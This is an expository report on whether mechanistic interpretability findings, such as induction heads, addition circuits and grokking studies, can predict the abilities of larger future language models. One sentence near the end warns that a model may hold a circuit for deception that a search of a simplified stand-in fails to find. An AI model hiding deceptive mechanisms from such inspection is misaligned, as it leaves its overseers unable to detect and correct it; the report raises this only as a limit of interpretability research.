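# Can mechanistic accounts of today's language models predict what larger future models will be able to do?

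## What is a mechanistic account of a language model, and what could it predict?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. To write a reply, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. ChatGPT and Claude both work this way.

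A language model acquires its abilities through training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. A mechanistic account explains a model's behaviour in terms of the parts inside the model, or the training process that built them, and how they produce the behaviour. Researchers have partial accounts of a few behaviours, such as copying repeated text, adding numbers and recalling facts. Whether an account of one model supports any forecast about a larger model that nobody has trained yet depends on the kind of account and on what one asks it to predict.

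### How a language model works

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what it computes, and a large model has billions of them. Training starts with random weights. A training program runs the model over existing text and scores each prediction. The score, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. After each batch of text, the program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. A model learns skills such as arithmetic and translation, when it does, because they help it predict the next token, although no part of the procedure specifies them.

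Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers (GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96). At every position in the text, a transformer keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers that starts as a code for the token at that position. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its own result to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and treat it as a communication channel because later layers can read whatever earlier layers have added. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block has several attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from earlier positions to the current one. The other block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately.

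Where a head copies from and what it copies are independent of each other. For the first, the head computes a query vector *q* at the current position *i* and a key vector *k* at every position up to it. The weight that position *j* receives is, leaving out a constant,

weight(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m)

so the positions whose keys best match the query get most of the weight, and the weights add up to one. For the second, the head computes a value vector at each position, averages these vectors with the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at position *i*.

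As models grow, their loss falls along a smooth curve, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve. One common form is L(N) = E + A/N^α, where N is the number of weights and researchers fit the constants E, A and α to a series of smaller models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, accept that such laws predict average loss before training begins, but hold that extrapolation can fail for individual capabilities. The average runs over every token in the text, and arithmetic makes up such a small share of them that a model could learn to add without visibly changing the curve.

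The word "capability" also needs defining. A model that completes "36 + 59 =" with "95" has shown one behaviour, and it may have met that sum in its training text. To credit it with a capability, we have to say which sums it must do, how often it must get them right, and whether it may write out intermediate steps. Barez and colleagues describe two kinds of circuit research. One looks for the components that reproduce a model's performance over a whole set of queries, and the other traces how a model arrived at its answer to a single query. A trace of one answer falls well short of explaining a capability. Most methods of both kinds also explain the choice of only one token, although a model often has to produce many tokens to exercise a capability.

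### Three kinds of account

Researchers can search a trained model for a circuit, a small set of connected components that together carry out one task. They usually intervene on a component, either by disabling it (ablation) or by replacing its output with what it produced on some other text, and measure how the model's answer changes. Their findings hold for one particular set of weights.

Researchers can also explain how training built the circuit, including which part formed first, what in the data made it useful, and why it formed when it did. Because this kind of explanation describes a process, they could in principle use it to predict something about the weights of models that have not been trained yet.

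One can also argue from a model's design, without examining its trained weights. A transformer with no attention layers can only predict the next token from the present one, because nothing in it moves information between positions. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but little beyond such pairs. Elhage and colleagues showed that a single attention layer without MLPs adds only patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an A earlier in the text makes C more or less likely after B. These limits apply to every model with these architectures, whatever its training data. One can argue from the training objective in a similar way. Text repeats itself, so a model that copies well will have a lower loss. Such arguments can show which mechanisms could form, or which would lower the loss if they formed, but not which will form.

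### The induction head

The induction head is the standard worked example, and all three kinds of account exist for it. It is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues discovered it in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. In the sequence A B C A B ?, where the letters stand for any tokens, the natural continuation is C, and two heads in different layers work together to predict it.

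| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Match with the current token, B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful | no |
| 2 | B | "A came before" | no |
| 3 | C | "B came before" | yes |
| 4 | A | "C came before" | no |
| 5 (current) | B | "A came before" | no |

The previous-token head, in the first layer, attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) adds that the head uses positional information to find the previous token and recodes that token as it copies it. The vector at position 3 can therefore store both that the current token is C and that the previous one was B, without mixing them up. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds a similar separation in the weights of a two-layer model, where only four subspaces of the residual stream (distinct sets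 of directions within the vector) are ever active, and one of them holds the first head's output.

Matching happens in the second layer, at position 5, where the model has to predict the sixth token. The induction head's query there encodes the current token, B. Its keys encode something else, namely the token *before* each position, because the head computes them from what the previous-token head left in the residual stream. The query therefore matches position 3. If t_i is the vector for the token at position *i*, the score before the exponential is roughly

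score(i, j) = t_i · W t_(j−1)

where the matrix W yields a large number when the two tokens are the same. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates the arrangement under the name that Elhage and colleagues gave it, K-composition: the earlier head acts on the later head's keys.

In the copying step, most of the induction head's attention is now on position 3, so its output carries the identity of the token there and raises the probability of C as the next token.

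An induction head works only because its keys are shifted by one position. Without the shift, a query for B would match the earlier B at position 2, and copying from there would produce another B. In a one-layer model, no earlier head has run to shift the keys, so the model has to rely on learned statistics about which tokens plausibly follow which. An induction head needs no such statistics, so Elhage and colleagues could put their account to a hard test. They fed their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, which resembles nothing in ordinary text, and the heads attended where the account required. They also checked the weights and found that the heads' composition had the sign that matching requires. They considered whether this check was circular, since they had chosen these heads for their strong composition, but answered that strong composition need not have that sign.

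Different circuits can produce the same behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a second circuit in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. In this circuit, an earlier head finds the previous B and copies its *position*, 2, to the current token. The later head adds one to that position and attends to position 3, so the model again predicts C.

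### How the induction head forms

The same 2022 paper, from the AI company Anthropic, followed 34 transformers through training. The largest had 13 billion weights, and the findings are now historical rather than a description of current systems. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model learned from its context by taking the loss at token 500 of a text minus the loss at token 50, averaged over many texts. Later tokens are normally easier to predict, so the difference is negative, and they also report it with the sign reversed, as an amount of learning. This amount was below 0.15 nats early in training, then rose to about 0.4 nats within a window of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens and stayed there. (Elsewhere the paper puts the window at 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models.) In terms of probability, the models at first gave the right token at most 1.2 times as much probability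 at position 500 as at position 50, and after the rise about 1.5 times as much, on a geometric average.

Induction heads formed in the same window. The overall loss curve has a small bump there, even though it averages over many tokens. The changes in individual predictions, including the mistakes, fit the mechanism. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at finishing the word "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier in the text. They got worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. One-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, showed neither the heads nor the gain.

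The evidence that induction heads cause learning from context is quite strong for small models without MLPs. When Olsson and colleagues disabled the heads in these models, almost all learning from context disappeared. They had no such ablations for their full-scale models and only about 15 snapshots of each training run, so the coincidence in timing is weaker evidence there. They also offered the alternative explanation that models may first learn to combine heads across layers at that moment, with induction heads only one of several results. In a further experiment, an altered architecture let one-layer models form the circuit, and their learning from context improved too. This made a causal role more likely but did not settle the question for large models. The paper's well-known claim that induction heads account for most learning from context in transformers of any size was a hypothesis,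 and Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence for large models as correlational.

The final value of the measure, 0.4 nats, was nearly the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion weights, which was among the larger models of its day. The large model predicted better at every position, but it gained most of its lead within the first ten tokens, before the range the measure covers. Although the measure is closely tied to a known mechanism, a forecaster who had only that number would have had no reason to expect that the larger model could do more.

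### Four targets of prediction

Prediction is part of what the field means by understanding. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. They hope to predict how a model will behave in novel situations and which capabilities will arise during training or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on narrower data). Elhage and colleagues had hoped, more tentatively, that reverse engineering might help to anticipate the safety problems of powerful models that nobody had built yet. Some of these predictions are harder than others, and it helps to sort them by how much changes between the model researchers studied and what they want to predict.

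Forecasting the effect of an intervention involves the least change, because the weights and inputs stay the same and the account only has to predict what happens when someone disables a part. For the sequence above, it predicts that disabling the previous-token head makes the match at position 3 fail, which should weaken the preference for C. Even this kind of forecast can be wrong, because two heads may do similar work, so that removing either one changes little. Barez and colleagues also report that a circuit typically explains only 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

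Behaviour on new inputs is harder to predict. An ablation shows that a head mattered on the prompts the researchers used. On other prompts, a different route through the model may give the same answer, or the head may contribute to a wrong one. Researchers usually judge a circuit by how well it recovers performance on a dataset they chose, so a good score is no evidence of how the circuit performs outside that dataset. The random-token test did use inputs outside such a dataset, and the account still worked because its rule does not depend on which tokens stand in for A, B and C. But the rule does require the pattern early in the text to continue later on, which does not happen in the "Mrs Potter" example.

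The next case is predicting later stages of the same training run, when the weights themselves change. A perfect wiring diagram of one of these models just before the window opened would contain no working induction head, and nobody could tell from it that one was about to form without a theory of training. Knowing the finished circuit does not supply that theory. Barez and colleagues note that ablating a head in a final model shows that the head is necessary at that checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), but leaves open whether the circuit's formation made the capability develop. Forecasts of when induction heads form therefore need the developmental kind of account. Olsson and colleagues also warn that the mechanisms may have kept changing after the window, even though their measure stayed flat.

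Predictions are hardest to make about a different model, whose size, data, training method and architecture may all differ, along with its seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights or the order of the data. For example, the prediction that a model will continue a repeated random sequence carries over from two-layer models to GPT-2, but the prediction that it will do so by means of a previous-token head may not, and a forecast about what an ablation would do in GPT-2 could then single out the wrong component. Greater size brings another risk, which Olsson and colleagues considered the most serious alternative to their own view. Larger models have more heads and so can form combinations that small models don't have room for, and above some size these might together contribute more to learning from context than induction heads do.

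Arguments from design do not fit neatly into this order, because they can succeed on the hardest target without helping with the easiest. For example, an ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form an induction head. This is true even of models nobody has trained, and one can know it without running an ablation. But such claims mostly rule things out, and they stop applying once engineers change the design. The design of a larger model with many layers permits induction heads and many other circuits, so the forecaster still has to work out which of them training will build and what tasks the model will be able to complete with them.

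## When does an explanation predict, and when has it only been fitted afterwards?

Researchers nearly always explain a language model's behaviour after they have seen it. Whether such an explanation can also predict what a different model will do depends on how explanation relates to prediction, which philosophers of science have disagreed about since the 1940s.

### Could every good explanation have been a prediction?

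In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. To explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions that held beforehand. In one of their examples, a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, and the column drops briefly before rising. The glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room for the mercury. Once the heat reaches the mercury, it expands more than the glass did. Anyone who had known these facts in time could have deduced both the drop and the rise. On this view, the only difference is that someone explaining an event already knows it happened and then supplies the premises, while someone predicting it derives it from the premises before it happens.

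Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. A driver may say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. They therefore counted this explanation as incomplete, since it omits the laws and most of the conditions that a prediction would need.

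The account of how an induction head works comes close to their standard. Given a model's weights and the text A B C A B, one can calculate that the head will raise the probability of C. The account of how the head forms is more like the explanation of the burst tyre. Copying lowers the loss, which helps to explain why training builds the head, but nobody could deduce from this that the head would appear after about 2.5 billion tokens rather than 25 billion.

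The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory* (1959) that biologists can give a good explanation of why some animals survived even if they could not have predicted it. Suppose a flood kills every animal in a region that cannot swim. The flood and the ability to swim explain which animals survived, but before the flood a biologist could have said only that swimmers would do better *if* one came. Scriven also gave the example of paresis, a brain disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop. The syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, but most people with untreated syphilis never develop it, so the best prediction for any one of them is that he will not.

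Much of what researchers know about circuits is conditional. Once a model has a circuit that copies text, that circuit explains the copying. Beforehand, researchers can say only that the model will copy text if training builds such a circuit. Scriven would accept the circuit as an explanation, while Hempel and Oppenheim would also ask for the conditions under which training builds it. A forecaster needs those conditions whichever view is right. Statistical modeling has a similar problem. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, complains that many disciplines use statistical models almost exclusively for causal explanation and assume that a model that explains well will also predict well.

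### Why it matters which came first

A researcher accommodates a result by building or adjusting an explanation to fit it after learning the result. *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* distinguishes prediction from accommodation by what the predictor knew, not by when the event took place. A claim about the inside of GPT-2 can therefore still be a prediction today if the person making it has not examined it, even if somebody else has. This report uses "prospective forecast" more strictly, to mean a prediction that the forecaster fixes before anyone has observed the result.

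Philosophers disagree about how much it matters whether a hypothesis came before the data. Ronald Giere held that only data a hypothesis predicted can support it, while John Maynard Keynes thought the order makes no difference. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) suggests that accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already known, is a bad method only when nothing in it guards against overfitting. A theory overfits when it captures the noise in the data as well as the underlying pattern. For example, a formula with ten adjustable constants can be fitted to ten points exactly, but its curve will usually miss the eleventh.

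Suppose one scientist builds a theory on half of the data and correctly predicts the other half, while another builds a theory on all of it. Her correct predictions are evidence that she did not overfit, but his good fit is not, because an overfitted theory would fit just as well. If he can show that he kept his theory simple for the amount of data he had, though, it may well be the better theory, since he used twice as much data. I find this persuasive up to a point, but outsiders can only judge whether he kept the theory simple enough if they can see how he worked.

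Circuit researchers have many ways to overfit. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which makes more than 10^43 possible sets of heads. Researchers choose the prompts, the measure of success and the threshold, then search for a set that reproduces the model's performance. The set they find may work partly by accident. Testing it on fresh prompts is an easy way to guard against this.

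### A score of 97 per cent, explained three ways

Suppose a model gets 97 per cent of three-digit additions right. Three accounts fit this result equally well, and a lot can depend on which one we choose. The model may have memorised 97 per cent of the sums. It may work through the columns one at a time and get each digit right 99 per cent of the time, which would give 0.99^3 = 0.970. Or it may work column by column with separate parts for the units, the tens and the hundreds, and none for any further column.

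| Account | Three digits | Ten digits | Wrong answers at three digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, with 97% of sums memorised | 97% | almost 0% | no particular pattern |
| One procedure repeated for every column, 99% accurate | 97% | 90% | 99% have a single wrong digit |
| Separate parts for three columns, each 99% accurate | 97% | almost 0% | 99% have a single wrong digit |

There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so a large model could plausibly store most of their sums. There are about 8 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers. Even if each sum took only one token, which is impossible, 100 trillion training tokens would cover about one pair in a million. A model that instead repeats a procedure for each digit, with 99 per cent accuracy each time, would get 0.99^10, or 90.4 per cent, of ten-digit sums right.

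These figures rest on simplifying assumptions. The lookup model always gets its memorised sums right and all others wrong. In the column-by-column models, a mistake in one digit does not make a mistake in another more likely, the 1 per cent error rate includes errors in carrying, and an extra digit at the front of the answer adds no chance of error. The repeated procedure also stays equally accurate however long the numbers are. Real models probably break all of these assumptions, and the last is the most doubtful.

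The accounts also give different predictions for a larger model. If greater size raises the accuracy of the repeated procedure from 99 to 99.9 per cent per digit, the ten-digit score rises from 90 to 99 per cent. A larger lookup table can add at most three points to the three-digit score and almost nothing to the ten-digit score.

A researcher can tell some of these accounts apart before running the ten-digit test. If the model works by columns, nearly all its wrong answers should have just one wrong digit, which is easy to check. But the errors can't show whether the model repeats one procedure for every column or uses a separate part for each of the three, because both accounts predict the same answers for three-digit numbers, including the same mistakes. To tell those two apart, a researcher would have to find out whether the same components handle every column.

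### Two published accounts of addition

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) locates the circuits that several language models use for short sums and examines the individual neurons in them. It finds neurons that follow simple rules, such as responding when a number falls within a certain range. For 36 + 59, one neuron might favour answers in the nineties and another answers ending in 5, which leaves 95. The paper concludes that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorising sums or following a general algorithm. In one model that Nikankin and colleagues could follow through training, these heuristics were the main source of correct answers from early in training.

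Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described something more orderly. In their account, a model represents a number partly as a set of positions on dials, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and adds two numbers by adding the angles. On the dial with period 10, 36 sits at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which points to 5, the last digit of the answer. On the dial with period 100 the angles add up to 0.95 of a turn, which points to 95. A network could do this with the identity

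cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

and the matching one for sines. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed by intervention that the dials matter to the answers, but could not isolate the step that multiplies the sines and cosines.

The two accounts may be compatible, even for the models that both teams studied, which include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A neuron that favours answers ending in 5 also responds to one direction on the dial with period 10. One team described the neurons, and the other described the representation that the neurons read and write.

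The two accounts suggest different experiments. If a model relies mainly on separate rules, disabling a few neurons should cause errors in particular groups of sums but not in others. If it uses the same rotation for every pair of numbers, disturbing the dial with period 10 should cause errors in the last digits of all sums but leave the tens roughly right. The accounts also have different implications for larger models. A larger model that relies on rules would have more and finer ones, so its accuracy would rise gradually, with gaps wherever training had built no rule. A larger model that uses dials might turn them more precisely or add one with period 1,000. Neither team made such a forecast in advance and then tested it on a larger model, although Nikankin and colleagues suggested that better arithmetic may need changes to training or architecture.

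Neither account covers ten-digit addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100, and Nikankin and colleagues used sums whose answers were one token. The answer to a long sum takes many tokens, and the model has to carry between them. Neither paper is evidence about whether larger models will learn to do that.

### When several accounts pass the same tests

More experiments might still decide between the accounts of addition. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's usual tests single out one explanation even in principle. They trained networks on simple logical functions such as exclusive-or, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough that they could search through every candidate explanation. Many different circuits within one network reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and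 a single circuit could have several interpretations. They also started from candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network whose internal states matched them under intervention. Several algorithms matched, some in more than one place.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, show how such ties can arise. They count a network L as implementing an algorithm H when a translation τ between their states satisfies

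τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every permitted intervention *i*, where ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. In words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening. But the same system can be carved up in more than one way. Take a circuit that checks whether two bits match, checks whether another two match, and then compares the results. One can describe it with two intermediate values, one for each pair. One can also describe it with a value for the first pair and another that already holds the final answer. Each description translates into the other without loss. Which one looks natural depends on which interventions a researcher treats as basic.

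In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish explanations that only reproduce a model's outputs from those whose steps also match its internal activations layer by layer. They argue that each model has a unique ideal explanation of the second kind. Requiring this match would rule out many explanations that fit only the outputs. It is less clear that it answers Méloux and colleagues, who already compared internal states in their search for algorithms and still found several that passed.

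A more practical reply, which Méloux and colleagues also discuss, is to stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation predict well or help people control the model. This seems to me the right response for forecasting, because two accounts that agree on every case a forecaster cares about are equally useful. Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, so an account that fits all four has no other input to fail on. But a language model has an unlimited supply of new inputs, and accounts that agree on the old ones can disagree on new ones, as the lookup table and the column procedure do at ten digits. A forecaster who chooses one of these accounts, perhaps for its elegance, risks trusting its forecast on exactly the inputs where its rivals disagree.

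### The extrapolator's circle

An account that is right about one model may still be wrong about the next. Biologists have long faced the same difficulty when they reason from animals to people. To know that a toxin acts in humans as it does in rats, they seem to need to know already how it acts in humans, which would make the rats unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Similarly, a researcher who wants to apply a small language model's circuit to a large one apparently has to find the circuit in the large one first.

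Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes three ways the two systems can differ. The mechanism may operate under different conditions, its parts may act with different strengths, or its structure may differ. Only the first is easy to correct for. GPT-2's second route to induction, in which a head passes along a position instead of a token, is a structural difference.

Steel's solution is to compare the two systems only at the stages that matter for the outcome. His main example is aflatoxin B1, a mould toxin that causes liver cancer in several animal species. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. The toxin goes through a series of stages in the body before it does damage, and the late stages form a bottleneck that any effect on the cancer has to pass through. If a change in human exposure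 produces a change at the bottleneck, then any differences at earlier stages have not blocked the effect. Researchers therefore need to compare humans with the animals at the bottleneck, and can leave most of the human mechanism unexamined.

The method works well for induction. Both routes in GPT-2 end with a later head that attends to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence and copies it. A researcher who finds such a head in a larger model can forecast that the model will continue repeated sequences, even without knowing which route leads to it. To forecast the effect of disabling an earlier head, the researcher would still need to know the route.

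Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, reports that the method requires a mechanism whose paths all push in the same direction. It shows only that a cause has an effect of a given kind in the new population, not how large the effect is. Russo adds that different mechanisms can produce the same statistical pattern, so successfully extrapolating the effect does not establish which mechanism produces it in the new population.

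Khosrowi's objection bears more directly on future models. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and developed cancer, and the question was what had caused it. Predicting the effect of something that has never happened is harder, because there is nothing yet to observe at the bottleneck. His example is a plan to hand out mosquito nets in a new region. The nets reduce malaria if people hang them over their beds, but in some places people have used them for fishing, and researchers cannot tell which will happen from data on a region without nets. Khosrowi suggests testing what can be tested, such as whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, and asking residents what they would do with a net.

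Nobody can inspect a model that hasn't been trained, but partial tests are possible. A developer can train smaller models on the same data or examine an early checkpoint of the large one, and either gives some evidence about whether the mechanism is forming. Some extrapolation may also need no mechanism at all, as Guala (2010) suggests in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, although he calls Steel's method of comparative process tracing the best analysis so far. Scaling laws are an obvious candidate, because they extrapolate a trend in loss from small models to large ones without tracing any process.

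### Grokking, explained backwards and forwards

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on all others. After much more training on the same examples, it suddenly starts getting unseen ones right too. Two 2023 studies of grokking used mechanisms in very different ways.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs in addition modulo 113, where sums start again from zero at 113. They took the finished network apart and found that it added by rotation, much as in Kantamneni and Tegmark's later account, using only a handful of frequencies. They then measured the loss at earlier checkpoints in two ways, first keeping only those key frequencies in the network's output and then keeping everything else. The circuit had been growing steadily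 well before performance on unseen pairs jumped, and the jump came when training removed the leftover memorisation.

The account of gradual growth was more than a fit made afterwards, because it would have failed if the measures had stayed flat until the jump. But nobody could have used the measures to forecast the jump, because they depend on key frequencies that differ between seeds, and the researchers had to read those off the finished network.

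Varma, Shah and colleagues, in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*, began with a theory of why training would switch from one solution to another when it penalises large weights. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every example it stores, while a circuit that computes the answer needs about the same weight however many examples there are. So there must be a critical amount of data below which memorising needs less weight than computing, and above which it needs more.

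The theory makes two odd predictions. If a network that has already generalised is trained further on fewer examples than the critical amount, it should go back to memorising and lose its ability on unseen cases. A network trained on roughly the critical amount should sometimes generalise late and only partly. Varma and colleagues looked for these effects and found both, which they named "ungrokking" and "semi-grokking". Nobody had reported either before, so the theory cannot have been adjusted to fit published results, although the paper is the only record of what Varma and colleagues expected and when.

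The efficiency theory cannot cover every case of grokking. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reports grokking in a small network trained without any penalty on large weights. Both 2023 studies of modular addition also concern tiny networks on artificial tasks, and researchers have run far fewer tests of this kind on language models. Still, the efficiency theory predicted what would happen under conditions nobody had tried, without a finished network to take apart, which is much closer to what a forecaster of larger models needs.

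### How to judge a mechanistic forecast

An explanation predicts a result only if someone fixes the forecast before seeing the result, ideally where others can check the date. *State of the field* observes that people see it as a kind of dishonesty when a scientist claims to have predicted a result that the theory was fitted to afterwards. That reaction makes sense if a theory deserves more credit for predicting a result than for being fitted to it. A language model researcher can also do this without meaning to, because once she has read about a new model's scores, she may find it hard to tell what she would have expected without them.

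The forecast must also be able to turn out wrong. "Larger models will be better at addition" is equally consistent with a model that adds using a lookup table, a bag of heuristics or a set of dials, so it tests none of these explanations. A useful forecast names the task, the conditions and a range of scores narrow enough that the result could fall outside it. The field is moving towards this standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as requiring falsifiable explanations, and Barez and colleagues note several recent calls for claims that others can refute and reproduce.

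People tend to forget to compare a mechanism's forecast with a simple baseline. Suppose that the repeated column procedure is the true account of the imaginary model above. Its scores for one, two and three digits would be 99, 98 and 97 per cent. The account predicts 90 per cent at ten digits, but so does a straight line through those three scores. A result of 90 per cent would therefore confirm the forecast without being evidence for the mechanism over the line. At 100 digits the predictions differ, because the procedure gives 37 per cent and the line less than 2. Forecasters should deliberately look for cases like this, where a simple trend gives a different answer, because they test whether the mechanism predicts better than the trend.

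Finally, an account should be tested on cases that played no part in building it, and how far those cases must differ from the original ones depends on the claim. Fresh prompts written to the same template are enough to show that a circuit does not merely fit the original prompts. A claim that the same circuit would form under another random seed has to be tested on a model trained from a new seed, and a claim about scale has to be tested on a model of a new size. For example, if researchers use models with one billion and seven billion weights to work out how a circuit changes with scale, they need a model of a third size to test their account.

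## Does a known mechanism predict how the same model handles unfamiliar inputs?

Predicting how a model will handle unfamiliar inputs is an easier test of a mechanistic account than predicting what a new model will do, because the weights stay the same and researchers have already analyzed the model. These inputs are called out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ systematically from the model's training text or from the text the researchers studied. If the account fails this test, there is little reason to trust it for a model with different weights.

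### A mistake predicted from a counting mechanism

Old emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of fixed width, so a model trained on them has to predict where each line will break from a list of tokens, without seeing the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does this. In one example, the lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. If the next word is "tin", the model writes it on the same line, since the word and its space bring the total to 46, but it starts a new line before "aluminum", which would bring the total to 51.

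Several attention heads in the first two layers together estimate how many characters have passed since the last line break. Other heads compare this count with the width of the previous line to determine how much room is left. Near the end of the network, the model compares the remaining room with the length of the word it was about to write.

Some of the counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one. Gurnee and colleagues found that in git diffs, which are records of changes to code, these heads attended to the marker @@ instead. The researchers then tried to make the model miscount by inserting @@ into ordinary prose, where it marks nothing. When they added it to the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to both @@ and the line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted a new line.

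To test whether any odd characters would have had the same effect, the researchers tried 180 two-character strings. The model had originally given the line break a probability of 0.79. Most strings lowered this moderately, and the line break remained the most likely next token. A few strings, mostly related to code or delimiters, lowered it much more. The probability tended to fall further when a string drew more of the heads' attention away.

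This comes close to a real prediction, because the model's ordinary line breaking gives no reason to expect that @@ would disrupt it. But Gurnee and colleagues had already seen the heads respond to @@ in diffs. Their new claim was that the heads would also respond to it in prose and that this would disrupt the count, but they did not say in advance by how much. They also chose a task the model does very well, and suspect that this is why its mechanism was so clear.

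### Simplified descriptions that stop matching

Researchers often study a simplified version of a model because the original is too complicated to interpret. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified versions still behave like the original on new inputs. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with twenty types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. The first layer seemed to compute how deeply each position was nested, and the second seemed to use that depth to attend to the right bracket.

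Friedman and colleagues then reduced the second layer's queries and keys to the few dimensions in which they varied most on training strings. With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on patterns of opening and closing brackets that had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original's predictions were still almost always right, but the simplified model's often differed from them. Someone who had studied only the simplified model would have predicted mistakes that the original does not make.

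Another simplification, which forced the head to put all its attention on the highest-scoring position, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original well at the nesting depths seen in training, but on deeper nesting it did slightly better than the original, which got about 75 per cent of those cases right.

The dimensions with the most variation captured coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even. These are enough for easy strings, but the original also used finer distinctions that accounted for little of the variance. Friedman and colleagues found the same problem in a four-layer model trained on Java code, where a head that behaved like an induction head generalised its copying better than their simplified version did. With that one head simplified, the model still agreed with the original on 75 per cent of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61 per cent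 in programming languages it had not seen.

These were small models, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. Barez and colleagues raise the same worry about the more elaborate stand-ins that researchers now train to imitate large models. For example, a model may have a circuit for deception even if a search of its stand-in finds none.

### Predicting which rule a model will follow

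Researchers can also study many models to test whether something they observe inside each one on familiar inputs predicts what it will do on new ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of round brackets. Two rules fit all the training strings. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

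| String | Opening minus closing, so far | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | accept | accept | training |
|)) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | reject | reject | training |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | accept | reject | testing only |

All 270 models classified at least 99 per cent of familiar strings correctly, but their answers on new strings varied. Sixty-six models accepted every new string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90 per cent of them. Another 18 classified the new strings by their first bracket, a shortcut they did not use on familiar strings.

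Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that track the nesting rule on familiar strings. They counted a head if, on at least 80 per cent of the relevant strings, the final position, where the model classifies the string, attended strongly either to exactly the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones or to exactly the other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected most of the test strings. About a third of the models that rejected most of the test strings had no head that met this criterion.

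They also compared the head with other ways to rank held-out models. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is chance.

| Information used | Held-out models, settings seen before | Held-out models, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of its attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
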